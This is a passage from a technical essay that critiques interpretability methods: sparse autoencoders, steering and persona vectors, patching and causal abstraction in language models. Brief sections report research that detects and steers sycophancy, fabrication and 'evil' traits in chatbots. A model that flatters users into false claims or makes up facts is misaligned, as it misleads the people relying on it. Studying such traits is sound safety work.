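If SAEs discovered the network's own variables, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's weights before training. They paired each unit of one SAE with a unit of the other so as to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a unit as shared if the encoder and the decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees.)

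Only 30% of the units were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 units on a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model. Smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the units without counterparts are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses. The slang directions that Kialy and colleagues found in Gemma might likewise be missing from a second SAE.

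The 30% figure depends on the SAEs' size and training. Overlap was lower with more units and higher with longer training. SAEs trained with the penalty on unit values overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 SAEs trained with that penalty had found more than 90% of units in common.

The fact that a unit is interpretable does not show that it depends on learned computation. Researchers usually test interpretability automatically. One language model reads passages on which a unit is active and writes a description, and the unit scores well if the description predicts where else it will be active. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and also obtained plausible descriptions. The word counts above suggest why. A unit that responds to the percent sign is easy to describe accurately,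 but it needs no learned computation because the sign is in the input.

### Unstable units in a stable region

To study units that fail to reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units each on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that unit's own. About 52% of units, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

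The unstable units mattered less than the stable ones. They were active less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable units for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable units still did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more. Unstable units also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, against 11.3% for stable units.

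The unstable directions differed from one SAE to another, but together they covered much the same region. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable units also accounted well for the unstable units of the others. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the directions they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With 20 directions in a plane, many different sets of directions can rebuild the same points about equally well, much as formality and politeness could be replaced by carefulness and friendliness.

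This is a good answer to the suspicion that seed dependence is just noise, and it suggests that researchers should report a subspace when the individual directions are not reproducible. By a standard measure of dimension, the unstable units in GPT-2 occupied about 60% as many dimensions as there are activations, compared with about 80% for the stable units. This is less help to someone looking for a particular variable, because a region of that size could hold a great many candidates. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their artificial example shows one way instability can arise, and they do not claim that it explains every unstable unit. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training did not remove the problem.

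Their most useful result for the salmon problem came from SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Descriptions of the SAEs' features could still score highly, but the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply. Checking for reappearance across seeds can therefore expose a random network when automatic descriptions fail to.

### Stable is not the same as true

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies the distinction between statistical and structural identifiability to SAEs. An SAE is stable in the paper's sense if independent runs give nearly the same directions and unit values, up to the order and sign of the units. Stability is necessary for finding the true concepts, because two runs that disagree cannot both be fully correct. Researchers can measure stability in a real network, but they have no list of the true concepts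 to compare the directions with.

They also prove that stable directions do not guarantee stable unit values. For example, two SAEs with the same four directions could describe the point $(7,7)$ above with entirely different units. They therefore measure both. To improve stability, they allow negative unit values, then add a penalty for overlap between directions that are active together, and finally replace the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table compares pairs of runs by the average similarity of their matched directions and the overlap between their sets of active units. The artificial data come from 4,096 random directions.

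| SAE | Similarity, artificial data | Overlap, artificial data | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| + negative values | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| + overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the full method is almost perfectly stable. On the activations of a real language model, it is slightly less stable than the ordinary TopK SAE it was meant to improve, even though it reconstructs the activations best of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. Good reconstruction and success on artificial data do not reliably predict stability on a real model.

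Even perfect stability would not show that the directions are the true concepts. Every run is trained to keep few units active, so all of them may split the activations in the same sparse way even if the network does not. Instability also doesn't prove that there are no true variables to find, because each SAE may be recovering part of a larger set, as the citation unit suggests.

### Latent states fitted to activations

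Researchers can also fit a latent variable model to activations, just as Smolin and Wilder fitted one to answers. The result is harder to classify than a probe or an SAE because the model uses data from inside the network, but its variables may only summarise those data.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, want variables that do for a language model what temperature and pressure do for a gas. They record the activations $x_t$ at a middle layer for all tokens up to token $t$. An encoder $f$ compresses these into a "macrostate" of 128 numbers, and a predictor $T$ forecasts the next macrostate from the current one alone. Training minimises

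$$\big\lVert T(f(x_t)) - \bar f(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute errors, where $\bar f$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. An encoder that gave every text the same macrostate would make the forecast perfect and useless. Ustaomeroglu and Qu rely on earlier work which found that training against a slow copy need not end this way.

The researchers compared how well different summaries of the activations predicted their own next values, and their summary predicted best for every model and dataset. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since they trained it to do this. A quantity can also be easy to predict but uninteresting, such as a token's position in the text, which is always one more than the previous token's.

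Their other tests are more informative. They recorded the macrostates of the open model GPT-OSS-20B while it solved mathematics problems, and sorted these states into twelve groups. Another language model named the groups after phases such as restating the problem or checking a result. One language model then described the course of a solution from its text, and another described it from the sequence of groups alone. A panel of models rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 5.74 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.52 when SAE units replaced the groups. The macrostates thus follow the phases of a solution fairly well, but so would a good summary of the text so far, because the phases are visible in the text. Fitting the same encoder to an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from the text.

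Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the first 5–10% of a reply to predict *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user who pushes a false or opposing claim. Macrostates fitted without labels predicted it better than chance, though not strongly. A version whose training included the sycophancy labels predicted it best, beating probes that read the activations directly. But the encoder in that version is partly a probe itself, so its success is weaker evidence that sycophancy is one of the network's natural large-scale variables.

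The macrostate is a specified function of the activations, but it is an internal variable only if later computation uses it. The encoder reads the whole text so far, and may build a summary that the network doesn't contain as a single variable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu mostly claim only that the macrostate is a useful large-scale description, and they define "mental state" operationally, as the coarse phase that the macrostate is meant to track. They also report that pushing activations towards a chosen macrostate changes how the model solves a problem, which is a different kind of evidence from showing that the macrostate can be computed from the activations.

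### Hidden regimes of reasoning

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, make a bolder claim from a similar fit. They compared four base models with versions trained further for step-by-step reasoning. They split each model's written reasoning into sentences, recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence, and trained an encoder to give neighbouring sentences similar short lists of numbers, $v_t$. They then assumed that at each sentence the model is in one of $K$ hidden regimes, $s_t$, and that

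$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij}, \qquad v_{t+1} = A_{s_t}v_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}.$$

Each regime has its own rule for how the numbers change. If $v_t$ were a single number, it might rise by 0.5 with each sentence in one regime and halve in another. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each sentence's regime and re-estimating the rules.

Harrasse and colleagues forecast the next $v_t$ better with a few regimes than with one linear rule, and the advantage disappeared when they shuffled the order of the sentences. They also abandoned partial solutions that looked unpromising, partly because those solutions spent time in regimes associated with wrong answers. This method beat a majority vote over complete solutions in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 4.5 percentage points over all twelve.

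The evidence for "persistent" in the title is weaker. In the Llama pair, the share of sentences followed by another in the same regime rose from 0.70 in the base model to 0.82 in the reasoning model. If every regime were equally persistent, the average stretch in one regime would grow from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6. The share rose from 0.74 to 0.79 in the 32-billion-parameter pair and hardly changed in the other two (0.78 to 0.79, and 0.78 to 0.77). In all four pairs, transitions between regimes departed further from random switching in the reasoning model, and the text of the paper, unlike its title, emphasises this result.

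Harrasse and colleagues call the regimes a "latent reasoning policy" and say they do not assume it sits in any particular component, but they also describe the regimes as governing the model's internal dynamics. They count as causal evidence a "state-swap" test, in which they shuffled the regime labels but kept the fitted rules. The forecasts got worse, which shows that the labels matter to the fitted model. The test did not change the language model, so it cannot show that anything in that model depends on the regimes. They also nudged base models towards the dynamics of reasoning models and report better answers on hard problems, which is evidence about the network itself.

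Another obstacle to treating the fitted regime as an internal variable is that the procedure estimates each $s_t$ from the whole sequence $v_1, \dots, v_n$, including sentences that the model had not yet written at time $t$. The network cannot have used a label that depends on its own future text. A researcher who wanted to claim that the regime is an internal variable would have to start from an estimate based only on $v_1, \dots, v_t$.

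Each model's activations come from its own written reasoning, so the comparison between base and reasoning models is also partly a comparison of texts. Models trained to reason write differently, so their activations would differ even if both networks processed any given sentence in the same way. Harrasse and colleagues found similar differences when they kept only problems that both models had solved, but two correct solutions can be very different texts. Running both networks on the same written solutions would separate the effect of the text from differences in how the networks process it.

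## What does changing the activations show?

A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the quantity and check whether the output changes as expected. They overwrite some of the activations at one layer, then run the later layers on the altered values. The prompt stays the same, so any difference in the output comes from the altered activations.

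### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known success is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts listed only the squares played, not the state of the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second network was trained without any games that began with one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorised games cannot explain.

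Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes trained on an untrained network. They then edited the activations to change the board that the probes decoded. Suppose black has a disc on E4, white has one on D4 and C4 is empty. Black may play C4, because this traps the disc on D4. If D4 were black, that line would no longer make C4 legal, though the change might make other moves legal. To turn D4 black, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified D4 as black. They did this at several successive layers, because each layer also takes in activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board.

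They tried 1,000 such edits and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If five moves were legal, for example, they took the top five predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Half the edits produced boards that no sequence of legal moves could reach, and for these the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

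This is strong evidence that the network uses the decoded board to choose moves. The transcript still described the old board, so a network that predicted moves directly from the transcript would not have switched to the new board's legal moves. Each edit also had its own set of legal moves, and a general disturbance of the activations would be very unlikely to match them across a thousand edits.

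The experiment left open how the network represents the board. Linear probes for black and white had done badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work very well if the labels are "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so that the label of an untouched disc changes every turn. They could then edit a square by adding a single direction to the activations, which changed the predicted moves as intended. The 2022 edits had worked because a flexible probe could convert one labelling scheme into the other. A successful edit can therefore show that a network uses some information without showing which coordinates describe it most simply.

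*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a report on the Alignment Forum, examined how the network computes the state of the board. It found evidence for many local rules that each determine the state of certain squares in certain situations, rather than one general procedure for updating the board. This finding is compatible with a board variable, because later layers can use a value regardless of how earlier layers computed it.

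Othello was an unusually favourable case because the researchers knew the rules and could calculate the correct outcome of every edit. With a variable like formality, nobody can calculate exactly which words a reply should contain after a 10-point increase.

### How a steering vector works

For traits such as formality, researchers usually add a *steering vector* to the activations. To compute one, they run the network on pairs of prompts that differ in the trait and average the differences between the activations at one layer:

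$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big].$$

Here $x_i^+$ is the formal prompt in pair $i$ and $x_i^-$ the informal one. With only three activations, suppose the formal prompts average $(3,2,1)$ and the informal ones $(1,1,1)$. The steering vector is then $(2,1,0)$. While the network writes a reply to some other prompt, the researchers replace the activations $h$ at that layer with

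$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength. Strength 0 leaves the network alone, and a negative strength should make the reply less formal.

The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to the trait. In one of the pairs that Venkatesh and Kurapath used for formality, one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These prompts also differ in medium, reader and probably length. The pair therefore changes several latent variables at once, and averaging over fifty pairs doesn't remove a difference that most of them share.

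### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied this method to chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts. For each trait, a language model wrote opposing instructions, such as to be evil or to be helpful. Another model scored the chatbots' replies from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those that had followed their instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of replies.

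Adding a vector made replies show more of its trait, and subtracting it made them show less. Strong steering also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, so the vectors changed more than the traits they were named after.

A steering effect alone doesn't show whether the network's ordinary behaviour depends on the same direction. Chen and colleagues therefore also varied the instructions and measured how far the activations at the last token of the prompt lay along each vector, before the model began its reply. These measurements correlated with the reply's trait score, with coefficients between 0.75 and 0.83. Most of the correlation came from large differences between instructions, and the measurements were less reliable for subtle differences.

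They also trained the models further on data that changed their personalities. The shift in activations along a trait's vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in that trait, compared with 0.34 to 0.86 for the vectors of other traits. This is useful evidence that the vectors distinguish between traits, but the ranges overlap, and a name like "evil" is only partly accurate for a vector that also tracks other bad behaviour.

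The same direction thus predicts a trait and can change it, which is much better evidence than either finding alone. But other vectors might also work, and if very different ones work equally well, the claim that this one is the network's direction for the trait needs more support.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many other vectors would do equally well. For a small change in the activations, the change in the network's next-token scores is approximately

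$$\text{change in scores} \approx \alpha J v,$$

where $J$, the *Jacobian*, is a table with one row per token and one column per activation. Each entry is the rate at which one token's score changes as one activation rises. The *null space* of $J$ contains every direction $n$ with $Jn = 0$, which means that a small step in that direction has no effect on the scores. Since $J(v+n) = Jv$, adding such a direction to a steering vector makes no difference either.

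Suppose there are three activations and two tokens, and

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad n=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\3\end{pmatrix},\quad J_1v=J_1(v+n)=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors $v$ and $v+n$ are about 53 degrees apart but have the same effect, because the third activation doesn't influence either token. Adding any multiple of $n$ to $v$ gives another equivalent vector, so there are infinitely many.

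Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument relies on reparameterised networks, which give the same outputs with different weights and activations. They accept that for a network with fixed weights, only the null space matters in practice.

The proof has a gap, because $J$ depends on the prompt. An activation that makes no difference to the next word of an email may matter a great deal in a joke. Suppose that for another prompt

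$$J_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad J_2v=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad J_2(v+n)=\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the two vectors have different effects. Only the zero vector is null for both prompts, so in this example the two prompts together fully determine $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two steering vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs for every prompt and every strength, but their proof takes a direction from the null space of a single $J$ and treats it as null for all prompts.

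An appendix explains that more prompts don't help if all their Jacobians share a null space. That is correct, but the paper still needs to show that they do share one. In its illustration, a network has 4,096 activations and a null space of 996 dimensions. Two unrelated null spaces of that size would generally share only the zero vector, because 996 + 996 is less than 4,096. The null spaces for different prompts are probably related, but how much they overlap has to be measured.

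The rank that Venkatesh and Kurapath measured cannot fill this gap. They recorded the activations for 200 prompts and calculated how many dimensions these occupy. 200 lists of activations can occupy at most 200 dimensions, so in a network with 4,096 activations, at least 3,896 dimensions would appear unused whatever the network does. The rank of the activations also measures something different from the rank of $J$. An activation that equals 5 on every prompt adds no variation, but raising it to 6 might change the output completely.

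There is also no general reason to expect an exact null space at the steered layers. A typical $J$ has about 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, so it can easily have no null directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions to have effects close to zero, which is plausible. But small effects can add up over many tokens, and the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the steering strength rises.

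### Testing whether other vectors steer equally well

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on two open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three traits: formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they computed a steering vector $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts and drew a random vector $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. They then compared replies steered with $v$ to replies steered with $v + v_\perp$, using ten replies to each of 100 new prompts. A simple program scored the replies from 0 to 1. The formality score was based on formal and informal words, sentence length and other features of style.

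For all three traits, the two vectors led to almost the same average scores. The averages differed by about 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted that the scores under the two vectors would correlate highly. With ten random vectors per trait, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41, so that part of the prediction failed, although noise in the scoring may be partly responsible.

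These experiments do not test the null-space argument directly, because a vector at right angles to $v$ need not be null. In the three-dimensional example, $(-1,2,0)$ is at right angles to $v = (2,1,0)$, but the first prompt's Jacobian turns it into a change of $(-1,2)$ in the scores. A perturbation in a random direction will usually have some visible effect, because only 20–25% of it lies in the null space, by the paper's estimate.

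The added vectors changed the next-token scores. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the scores by a distance of 43.7 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Adding the random vector $v_\perp$ moved them by another 40.9, about 94% as much. If $v_\perp$ had been in the null space, this second distance would have been close to zero.

Both changes also look small for a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, since a distance of 43.7 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.11 per token. That would multiply a token's odds relative to an unchanged token by about 1.12. The formality vector may therefore have done very little at this strength, although the average could hide larger changes for a few likely tokens.

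Another of the paper's results supports the same conclusion. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with the random vector alone, without $v$, and report that it was between 95.9% and 100.6% as effective as $v$, depending on the trait and the model. Under the null-space explanation it should have had no effect, since a null vector does nothing by itself. Random directions are also very unlikely to raise formality, politeness and humour almost exactly as much as the vectors computed for them. More likely, neither vector moved the scores far from those of unsteered replies. Suppose unsteered replies average 0.80, the formality vector raises this to 0.81 and the random vector leaves it at 0.80. Dividing the random vector's average by the formality vector's gives 99%, although the random vector produced none of the increase.

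Steered replies must therefore be compared with unsteered ones. Venkatesh and Kurapath plotted formality at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, but the differences they report from those plots, all below 0.023, are between the two vectors at the same strength. The effect sizes for the other traits also compare one steered condition with another. If a trait doesn't clearly rise from its level at strength 0, the two vectors can agree because neither works. Chen and colleagues' vectors substantially changed the traits they targeted, so repeating the test with those would be more informative.

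### What similar scores leave open

The conclusion that a trait score does not fix a direction survives these objections, and a simpler argument supports it. To a first approximation, the change in the average trait score over any fixed set of prompts is

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\, a^\top v,$$

where $a$ contains the rate at which the average score changes with each activation. This is one equation for all the entries of $v$. If $a = (0.10, 0.05, 0.05)$, then $(2,1,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$ both raise the score by 0.25 at strength 1. No activation is irrelevant here, and the two vectors may affect individual tokens quite differently. In a network with 4,096 activations, one score leaves 4,095 dimensions undetermined, whatever the null space of $J$ is.

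Measuring more outcomes rules out more vectors. If researchers also require that a formality vector leave politeness, accuracy and length unchanged, each requirement adds an equation, though four equations still leave 4,092 dimensions unconstrained. In Othello, the predictions after an edit have to include the right moves and exclude the wrong ones for a thousand different boards. Researchers need only the formality score to show that a vector *can make* replies more formal, but they need to test much more detailed predictions to show that it *is* the network's formality direction.

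A defender of steering vectors can reply that researchers don't choose $v$ by its effect alone. They compute it from how the network's activations differ between formal and informal prompts, and most vectors with the same effect would not meet that condition. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest strengthening the condition by computing vectors from academic, business and legal texts and keeping only what the vectors have in common, which should remove jargon and other features specific to one setting. Requiring a direction both to vary with the trait and to affect the output is reasonable, but one component of the direction can vary with the trait while a different component affects the output.

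### An illusion in subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed this in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied *subspace patching*, an interchange intervention that replaces one component of the activations on one input with the same component from another input. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ the activations on the input being changed and $h'$ those on the other input, the patched activations are

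$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big[u^\top(h'-h)\big]\,u.$$

Patching takes the size of the change from a real input, whereas in steering the researcher chooses it. If patching a direction from a sentence about Mary into a sentence about John makes the network answer as if the sentence were about Mary, this suggests that the direction carries the name, but doesn't establish it.

A network with one input $x$, activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$ shows what can go wrong. The output always equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third activation. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is zero on every input, though changing it would change the output. The table gives the results of patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$.

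| Component patched | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second activation | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third activation | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly, even though patching either the first or the second activation alone does nothing. Because the two inputs differ in the first activation, patching along the diagonal also raises the second activation from 0 to 2, which raises the output by 4. The patch therefore changes the output through a route that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call the first activation's direction *disconnected* and the second's *dormant*.

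They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They studied a part of one layer that expands 768 numbers to 3,072 activations, then multiplies these by a fixed matrix to get 768 numbers again. Patching along one direction in these activations, chosen to maximise the effect, shifted the model's preference between the two names, but replacing all 3,072 activations did not. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction in the matrix's null space.

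At this point in the network, a matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it must have an exact null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. This null space is the same for every prompt because the weights are fixed. A steering vector added to the 3,072 activations would therefore have many exact equivalents, as Venkatesh and Kurapath claim.

Makelov and colleagues also patched a direction at a place where earlier work had traced the information about the names. That direction kept most of its effect when they removed the null-space part, and they did not conclude that subspace patching is useless. Lin and Liu (2026) discuss causal claims in interpretability in another paper titled *Position*. They use the term "pathway exclusivity" for the assumption at issue here, that a patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and argue that researchers who make causal claims from patching should state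 it openly.

### The reply

In 2024 Wu, Geiger and colleagues published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones.

A network that adds two numbers illustrates the objection. Let the activations be $(a, b)$ and the output $a + b$. Anyone would say that the first activation carries $a$. Now compare the inputs $(1,4)$ and $(4,1)$, which both give 5. Patching the first activation from the second input into the first gives $(4,4)$ and an output of 8, exactly as it should. But the first activation's direction can also be written as a mixture:

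$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two inputs differ along $(1,-1)$, but moving in that direction never changes the sum. Moving along $(1,1)$ does change it, but the two inputs have the same value in that direction. The correct explanation therefore combines a disconnected direction with one that looks dormant, as the illusion does.

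Wu and colleagues are right that such a mixture doesn't prove an explanation wrong. But the two examples differ when more inputs are tested. In the adding network, the direction $(1,1)$ seems dormant only because the two inputs have the same sum. It no longer seems dormant with $(1,4)$ and $(4,2)$, whose sums differ. In the network with three activations, the second activation is zero on every input, so testing more inputs would never show it in use. Calling an explanation an illusion requires evidence that the route is dormant on all the inputs the explanation is meant to cover.

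Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about both the definition and how often real patching results mislead. The small examples show that a patch can mislead and that a mixture alone is not enough to identify a misleading patch, but they can't show how often real results mislead.

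It is also hard to establish that a route in a real language model is idle. Wang and colleagues had earlier found backup components in GPT-2 Small on the same name-completion task. These components contribute little until the main ones are disabled, when they do much of the main components' work. An explanation based on a patch that works through a backup component is wrong about how the model normally completes the sentence, but it may be right about what the model does when the usual route fails.

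## Can causal tests single out one mechanism?

The patching experiments on GPT-2 tested one direction at a time. A harder test starts with a complete hypothesis about how the network computes its answer and checks whether the network responds to many different changes as the hypothesis predicts. A simple causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if the two match under corresponding interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this relation as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms networks run.

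### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third:

$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S + c.$$

These equations are the high-level model. The researcher also needs a mapping that specifies which activations carry $S$. To test both, the researcher picks two inputs, a base $(1,2,4)$ and a source $(4,5,2)$. On the source, $S$ is 9. With this value in the calculation for the base, the high-level model predicts $9 + 4 = 13$. The researcher then runs the network on the source, copies the activations that supposedly carry $S$ into a run on the base, and lets that run finish. Without this interchange intervention, the network would output 7. If it now outputs 13, the hypothesis has passed one test.

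A rival hypothesis, that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first, predicts $1 + (5 + 2) = 8$ when that sum is swapped. Some pairs of inputs are less useful because both hypotheses predict the same output, as with the source $(4,5,7)$, where both predict 13.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the prediction is right:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{x}\sum_{x'} \mathbf{1}\big[Y_{\text{model}}(x,x') = Y_{\text{network}}(x,x')\big].$$

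Here $x$ is the base, $x'$ is the source and $N$ is the number of possible inputs. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. When there are too many pairs to test, researchers use a random sample. The test requires an exact prediction, so to test a formality variable, a researcher would have to pick an output that the high-level model determines, such as whether the next words are "do not" or "don't".

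A hypothesis can get a perfect score even if it misdescribes the network. For example, a network could keep $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate activations and add them all in one step. Swapping the first two activations then gives $4+5+4 = 13$, and swapping the last two gives $1+5+2 = 8$, so both hypotheses have an IIA of 1, although the network does not add in two steps. Swapping the first activation alone gives $4+2+4 = 10$, which shows that the first two activations carry $a$ and $b$ separately, not only their sum.

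### Learning the mapping

A variable need not have activations of its own. Suppose a network computes $h_1 = S + c$ and $h_2 = S - c$, and outputs $h_1$. The activations are $(7,-1)$ on the base and $(11,7)$ on the source. Swapping $h_1$ gives 11 and swapping $h_2$ leaves the answer at 7, so neither gives 13. But after a rotation by 45 degrees, the coordinates are

$$z_1 = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,S, \qquad z_2 = \frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,c.$$

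Swapping $z_1$ and rotating back gives the activations $(13,5)$, and the network answers 13.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher decides how many rotated coordinates the variable may occupy. The remaining coordinates can carry other variables or, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes, activity that has no effect on the behaviour. For a base with activations $h$ and a source with activations $h'$, the swap is

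$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big[M R h' + (I-M) R h\big],$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $M$ keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero. For each training pair, the high-level model supplies the answer $y^*$ that the network ought to give after the swap. DAS then adjusts $R$ in small steps to reduce

$$-\sum \log p(y^* \mid h_{\text{new}}),$$

which makes the network more likely to give those answers. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the researcher measures IIA on pairs that DAS did not train on. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that it also learns how many coordinates to swap, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

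The original DAS experiments found perfect alignments for an equality variable (whether two things are equal) and an entailment variable (whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal"). The entailment variable consisted of parts that carried the identities of the words, much like the activations that carry $a$ and $b$ separately. The equality variable did not break down in this way, so there is stronger evidence that the network computes equality as a variable of its own.

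### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether causal tests leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, or nearly so, for other explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

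In one search, Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible *circuit*, a subset of a network's neurons and connections, with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

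In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that carry the intermediate results. They found 159 mappings that had an IIA of 1 and met their minimality condition. Each algorithm had at least one such mapping, so the test determined neither the algorithm nor its location.

They repeated both searches on many networks. As the number of neurons per layer rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the circuit search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping.

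Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both counts. The decline was significant up to four gates, and adding more made no significant difference. This gives some hope for language models, which must use the same neurons for many tasks. But language models are also much larger, and larger networks had higher counts.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They searched only the narrow final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with any valid circuit in the first part, so if the whole network has any valid circuits, it has at least 3,209. The result shows that many circuits can be valid even when a network is trained on realistic data, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks, because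 the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network.

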